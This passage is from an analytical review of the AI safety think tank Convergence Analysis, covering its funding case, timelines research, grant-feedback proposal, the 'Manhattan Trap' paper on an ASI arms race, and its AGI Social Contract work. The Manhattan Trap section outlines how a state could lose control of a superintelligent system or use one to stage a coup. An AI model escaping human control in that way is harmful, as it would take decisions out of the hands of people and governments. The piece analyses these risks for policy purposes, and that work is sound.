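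The largest plan would have required Convergence to raise more than one and a half times the $2.53 million it received in contributions from 2020 to 2024. Its spending had already grown from $136,000 in 2022 to $978,000 in 2024.

### Continuation or expansion

Convergence Analysis bases its case for funding on what a small team had achieved with $950,000, including "field-defining work", influence on regulation, and contact with people in several sectors. It adds that it was improving how it chose projects and had started 2025 strongly. As an example of a satisfied user, it mentions an organisation it calls FLF, which commissioned research that became a report on training data attribution (tracing a model's outputs to the data behind them) and expressed strong interest in working together again. It also mentions researchers at the US AI Safety Institute, who used a paper on how the US government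 might gain control over AI labs without nationalising them.

The team published steadily and ran a conference that outside experts attended, and a client liked its work enough to consider more. This is reasonable evidence for continuing the work, and a donor who doubts the claimed policy influence could still fund another year of it.

It is much weaker evidence for expansion, because it describes what nine people did and gives little indication of what a tenth or twentieth would add. Convergence says it is "confident" that it could double the team effectively. To support that, it could have listed projects it had turned down for lack of staff, or shown how output changed when the team last grew. Managing 20 people in several countries is also a different job from managing nine, and the strategic plan adds only two people in operations.

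Some of the proposed hires are easier to justify than others. A fundraising specialist would cost roughly $70,000 to $100,000 a year at the rates above, and Convergence expects the specialist to recover "the cost of this hire and more". That target is believable, since individual donations brought in at least twice that amount in two months of early 2025, and a donor could check after a year whether the specialist had met it. A communications director would work on getting research to decision-makers, the weakest part of the theory of change, while more researchers would add to the part that already worked best. The sensible offer to a cautious donor would have been the base plan plus either the fundraising specialist or the communications director, but Convergence did not price that option.

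### How readers responded

The posts drew little public response. On the EA Forum, the review has 39 karma and no comments. The LessWrong copy of the launch post has 23 karma and one comment.

Low karma and a lack of comments are common on the Forum. Of the 50 posts published there between 19 March and the evening of 24 March 2025, when Kristoffersson posted the review, 20 have no comments and only 13 have more karma than the review. One of those 13, Neel Nanda's essay on research and strategy, has 120 karma and also has no comments. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours drew 121 comments that week when it announced that it would focus more on AGI. That announcement affected many readers' plans, while the review gave most readers nothing to decide unless they were considering a donation.

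Convergence could attract discussion when it made an argument. *The Manhattan Trap*, a January 2025 paper against a race to superintelligence, has 86 karma and 11 comments on LessWrong. The silence on the review is therefore poor evidence that people disliked Convergence, and almost no evidence of what donors thought, since they usually decide in private. But nobody on the Forum questioned the review's claims, for example by asking which words in the EU code came from Convergence or what had become of the US reporting rule.

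### A proposal for funders

Organisations that apply for grants often get even less feedback than that. Kristoffersson sent one funder an idea for changing this and posted it on the Forum. He accepted that funders could not write to every applicant, and suggested they record simple scores for each application and publish the totals. A funder might report, for example, that 30% of applications did not pursue its AI safety objectives, that it would fund another 20% if it had more money, and that some share had a flaw in their theory of change. Applicants could perhaps also request some of their own scores by automatic email.

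His main reason is that funders influence even the projects they reject, because people design projects around what they think will win a grant. Better information would help applicants improve their proposals and the work itself. It would also help the funder's donors see what the funder would do with more money.

He expected the objection that applicants would game the published criteria, and answered that if the criteria are good proxies for value, trying to meet them will improve both applications and projects. This works for some criteria but not others. Applicants who hear that many proposals were hard to understand can only respond by writing more clearly, which helps everyone. But if they hear that many had a weak theory of change, they can either fix the project or just describe the same one more convincingly. The proposal is therefore safest for faults that are hard to hide, and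 for plain facts such as how many projects a funder would support with a larger budget.

Some funders already publish part of what Kristoffersson wanted. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, reported that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants on existential risk, accepted 159 of 825 applications (19.3%). It turned down 153 at a first look and 513 after a fuller evaluation. Applicants can see from these figures how hard the competition is, but not why most of the 513 failed. SFF's table of further funding comes closer, since it showed roughly how much more money the fund would have needed before giving Convergence another grant.

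## The priorities set for 2025 and what followed

In the review, Convergence Analysis explained why it wanted to spend the money on four priorities. The largest project, the AGI Social Contract, grew out of Threshold 2030 and covered economic policy after AGI, for which Convergence thought nobody had made concrete proposals. AI and International Security was about keeping national security fears from escalating into a race between states. AI Awareness continued the outreach work, because people were curious about AI but knew too little to support safety work or make informed decisions about their own futures. Convergence also expected major public backlashes as AI passed certain thresholds.

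The fourth priority, "AGI is Near", was still exploratory, but it called the other three into question. Convergence thought AGI or TAI might well arrive within five years. If so, normal research, advocacy and think-tank work "may no longer be effective in a world under transformation".

### The case for short timelines

Kristoffersson's own estimate was somewhat longer. He gave it in reply to an EA Forum user who had said that prioritising existential risk seems to require longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. He argued that it only requires thinking a catastrophe is close enough in time. In a short piece from 2020 he had used 50 years as a cautious horizon for a great technological transformation. He said his personal figure might have been 20 to 30 years then and might be 10 in 2025, which moves the date from the 2040s to about 2035.

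The detailed case for 2035 is in Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, which Zershaaneh Qureshi published in February 2025. Qureshi concentrates on two ways AI could improve that fast. One is compute scaling, which means training AI systems with ever more computing power. It leads to TAI by 2035 if computing power remains the main limit on progress and developers can get enough of it in time. Sceptics doubt both conditions, because developers may run short of data or need new kinds of algorithm, and may run out of money and electricity before they have enough computing power. Nobody knows how much computing power TAI would take.

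The other is recursive improvement, in which better AI makes it easier to improve AI. In the direct version, developers run many copies of an AI system that can do a researcher's job. These copies build a more capable generation, which builds the next. In the indirect version, companies reinvest what AI earns, or competition between states brings in more resources. Sceptics answer that the easy discoveries will run out. Qureshi accepts this as a reason to doubt sustained exponential growth, but argues that much slower progress could lead to TAI within ten years.

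Five of the seven scenarios combine these mechanisms:

| Scenario | Compute scaling | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Straight Path | Continues | Nothing more is necessary |
| Rising Tide | Stalls | Reinvestment and other indirect effects restart progress |
| New Spark | Stalls | Automated research keeps up the current pace, and TAI is already close |
| New Engine | Stalls | Automated research speeds progress up, even if TAI is far away |
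| Dual Engine | Continues | Automated research speeds progress up further |

The other two rely on a new approach to AI. Qureshi does not pick a most likely scenario, but argues that having so many routes should make people more confident in short timelines. This is only partly right, because separate routes add to the total probability, but the number of scenarios depends on how finely an author divides them. Merging New Spark and New Engine would reduce the count to six without changing the chance of TAI by 2035.

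Progress since then has favoured Qureshi's conclusion. Wold (2026), in *Trygg KI*, reports that a leading AI company says it has crossed its own safety threshold because AI now speeds up AI development so much. This is direct recursive improvement, which rules out Straight Path, where none occurs. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, reports that in a single week in November, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's AI system Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory five hours apart.

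Qureshi had written that if direct recursive improvement began within a few years, it would be hard to argue that transformative AI would not follow by 2035. The remaining doubt is mostly about how quickly society will change, since AI's abilities alone do not make it transformative.

### Whether a think tank still has time

In Convergence's theory of change, research leads to agreement among experts, then to advice, and finally to a decision. Suppose a project starts in March 2025, spends a year on research and another year winning support, and a government then needs two years to act. The policy would take effect in March 2029. If AGI comes ten years after the project starts, the policy has six years to do some good, but if AGI comes after five, it has only one. These durations are invented but not especially pessimistic. Biden ordered the US reporting rule, and it was still a proposal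 nearly 15 months later, when Trump revoked the order.

"AGI is Near" is therefore an argument against much of what Convergence does. The review does not resolve this conflict, and Convergence named no project it would drop or change as a result.

A think tank that took the five-year case seriously could still be useful. It could advise officials and companies directly and publish later, so that its research reached them sooner. It could also prepare plans for an emergency, when a government may decide in weeks what normally takes years. Convergence had started on this with *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a paper it wrote with outside researchers.

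Kristoffersson raised a related point about timing with a supporter of a pause in AI development. He cited Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, who argues that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest and a pause would matter most. If Shulman is right, a small group should work out in detail how a pause would operate and save its influence for that later period.

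Different kinds of work also suit different timelines. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage on timelines of 2 to 10 years, while efforts to improve a future without one have the most on longer timelines. By that standard the AGI Social Contract suits long timelines, yet Convergence made it the largest project in a year when it thought AGI might be five years away. But Convergence expected the project to matter in the near term, which is plausible if many jobs disappear before AGI arrives.

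The exploratory research on "AGI is Near" seems to have produced little public work. As of May 2026, LessWrong's page for Convergence listed no publication by that name.

### The Manhattan Trap

Convergence's security work followed from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), a paper it published that January. Katzke and Futerman respond to people who want the United States to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) before China does. ASI is AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a race to build it is a bad idea even if the assumptions behind the race are true.

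One assumption is that ASI gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden leap in ASI's abilities, because rivals could match or stop a gradual improvement. ASI must also be able to defeat nuclear deterrence. The other assumption is that governments are rational, put their own survival first and understand the consequences of ASI.

The first danger is war. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Better security does not help the United States here. If China can steal the research, the US gains little or no lead, and if China cannot, it has more reason to attack.

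The US could avoid this only if China did not understand the stakes, did not know how far the project had progressed, or thought it could still win. But China would not be racing if it did not understand the stakes, and a project of this size would be hard to hide. If China thought it could still win, the race would be so close that the US would have no time to spare for safety.

A state that avoids war may then lose control of its ASI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is in general. But losing control of a system that can defeat armies would be catastrophic, and the sudden leap that makes it decisive would leave little time to develop controls. Even a controlled ASI would give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. That would make a coup far easier, so a government that raced to build ASI to protect democracy could end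 up destroying it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Each state prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. With the numbers they use, a state's payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

(Their own table seems to have the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round. Read in the usual order, it makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does, which contradicts their text.)

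If the rival holds back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 1 + *q*, so a state should hold back whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that treaty verification could be "far from perfect".

In another, much less encouraging example from the same paper, the US thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds ASI. It also thinks that if it doesn't build ASI, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. To change its mind, a treaty would have to bring the chance of a Chinese ASI below 10%, so the US would need to be more than 90% confident in China's restraint. Adding the risks of war and a coup would lower that figure, but how reliable verification needs to be depends on how dangerous each government thinks its own project is.

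Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because an ASI project would need huge data centres that other states could observe. They say arms control tends to fail when inspections reveal too many other secrets, which happens most with technologies that are widespread in society and look alike in civilian and military use. They accept that AI in general fits this description, but think an ASI project would be an exception.

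Readers who commented on the paper disputed this, and they were probably right. One saw no clear line between useful AI and superintelligence, because AI that gets better at ordinary tasks also gets better at improving AI. Another expected a state ASI project to release useful products along the way, which the Manhattan Project could not do. The self-accelerating AI that Wold describes comes from a company, not a separate state project. A treaty would have to restrict that company's main work, and this would be close to the general AI control that Katzke and Futerman consider infeasible.

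Another reader thought China could hide a data centre in a factory that already draws power to make steel. Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. But if a country did hide a project, that would also weaken their argument about war, since a rival cannot attack a project it does not know about.

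Other objections were about the payoffs. Some were that ASI might make one country much richer without threatening the rest, or that a government might want to win alone even if people in both countries would be safer if both held back. If winning alone is worth more than 10 in the table, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. One commenter thought commercial pressure would have the same effect.

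*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, published in AI Frontiers, restates the argument for a policy audience. It compares the cost of the Manhattan Project, about $30 billion in today's money, with the $100 billion to $500 billion that investors promised to Stargate, a US data-centre venture. Convergence also supervised a small group of junior researchers on the subject through SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research.

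### The AGI Social Contract

Deric Cheng led the economic work. FIG, which runs research fellowships, listed him under Convergence for its spring 2025 programme. Each fellow would spend about 12 weeks on a paper about one concrete economic policy. The project description ambitiously predicted that the collected papers would "immediately become the seminal work" in the field.

On 10 April 2025 Cheng launched an anthology with the essay *Forging a New AGI Social Contract*. Most people now get income, security and some bargaining power in return for their work. The essay argues that AGI could end this arrangement by replacing many cognitive jobs, while wealth flows to the owners of capital and governments lose tax revenue, and that better institutions could prevent this. The 14 contributors include the economist Anton Korinek, two Google DeepMind researchers and Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall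 Trust, a non-profit founded that year to work on the same problem. A month before the launch, Convergence had claimed that no organisation was working on it.

In August Cheng organised a week-long AGI Social Contract summit in Sweden, with 18 people from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the OECD. By then he was director of research at the Windfall Trust, according to Perrigo's TIME article *The AI Summit Where Everyone Agreed on Bad News* (2025). He has the same title in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How to Rebuild the Social Contract After AGI with Deric Cheng*.

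The summit produced four draft statements:

- AI will probably increase inequality within countries and leave many working- and middle-class families worse off.
- It will also increase inequality between countries that have AI infrastructure and countries that do not.
- Without intervention, wealthy people and companies may come to dominate politics and weaken democratic institutions.
- As labour loses its value, most people could lose power, and with it some of their well-being and sense of purpose.

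Cheng first described these as a consensus. After the article was published, he told TIME that some attendees disagreed with some of them and that everyone had attended in a personal capacity. TIME then corrected the article.

The statements are based on the argument that workers in rich democracies live well partly because they can refuse to work. If employers no longer need them, wages could fall even while the economy grows. Attendees suggested new international institutions, modelled on the IMF, to share the wealth from AI between countries. They also suggested trials of basic income and shorter working weeks. Such trials would show how people behave with a guaranteed income, but not how a government could fund one after losing much of its revenue from taxes on wages.

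Perrigo does not mention Convergence, and neither does Emerge Lakefront's *AGI Social Contract Panel Discussion* (2025), which announced the summit's public session. Convergence may have helped without being named, but its largest project for 2025 seems to have continued mainly under Cheng at another organisation.

### After June 2025

It is unclear whether Convergence still operates in late 2026, or with what team. Its last dated public work is from April 2025, two months before its money was due to run out. That month Cheng launched the anthology, and Kristoffersson and Gwyn Glasser published recommendations for the US AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's plan for national AI policy. In May 2026, LessWrong's page for Convergence listed nothing newer than Cheng's essay. The page is incomplete, since it omits the impact review, but the longest earlier gap between its entries after the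 2024 launch was just over four months.

Convergence had planned a tour for *Building a God* starting in May 2025, with talks and town hall discussions in major cities across the US and Canada. No later post on LessWrong's page reports on the tour, so it is also unclear whether it took place. A review of 2025 would have been due around March 2026, but in May 2026 the newest post on Kristoffersson's LessWrong page was still the 2024 review.

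At least one senior member of the team, Cheng, had left and was at the Windfall Trust by August 2025. Justin Bullock may have left too, since the anthology lists him under Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, but he could have held both positions.

Other signs that Convergence continued are weaker. Zvi Mowshowitz included it in his 2025 guide for donors. Its donation page on Every.org was still up in December 2025, but such pages can stay online long after an organisation stops work. Kristoffersson's EA Forum profile lists him as Convergence's CEO, but the profile is undated. The organisation's 2025 tax return would be better evidence, because it would show how much it raised and spent that year.
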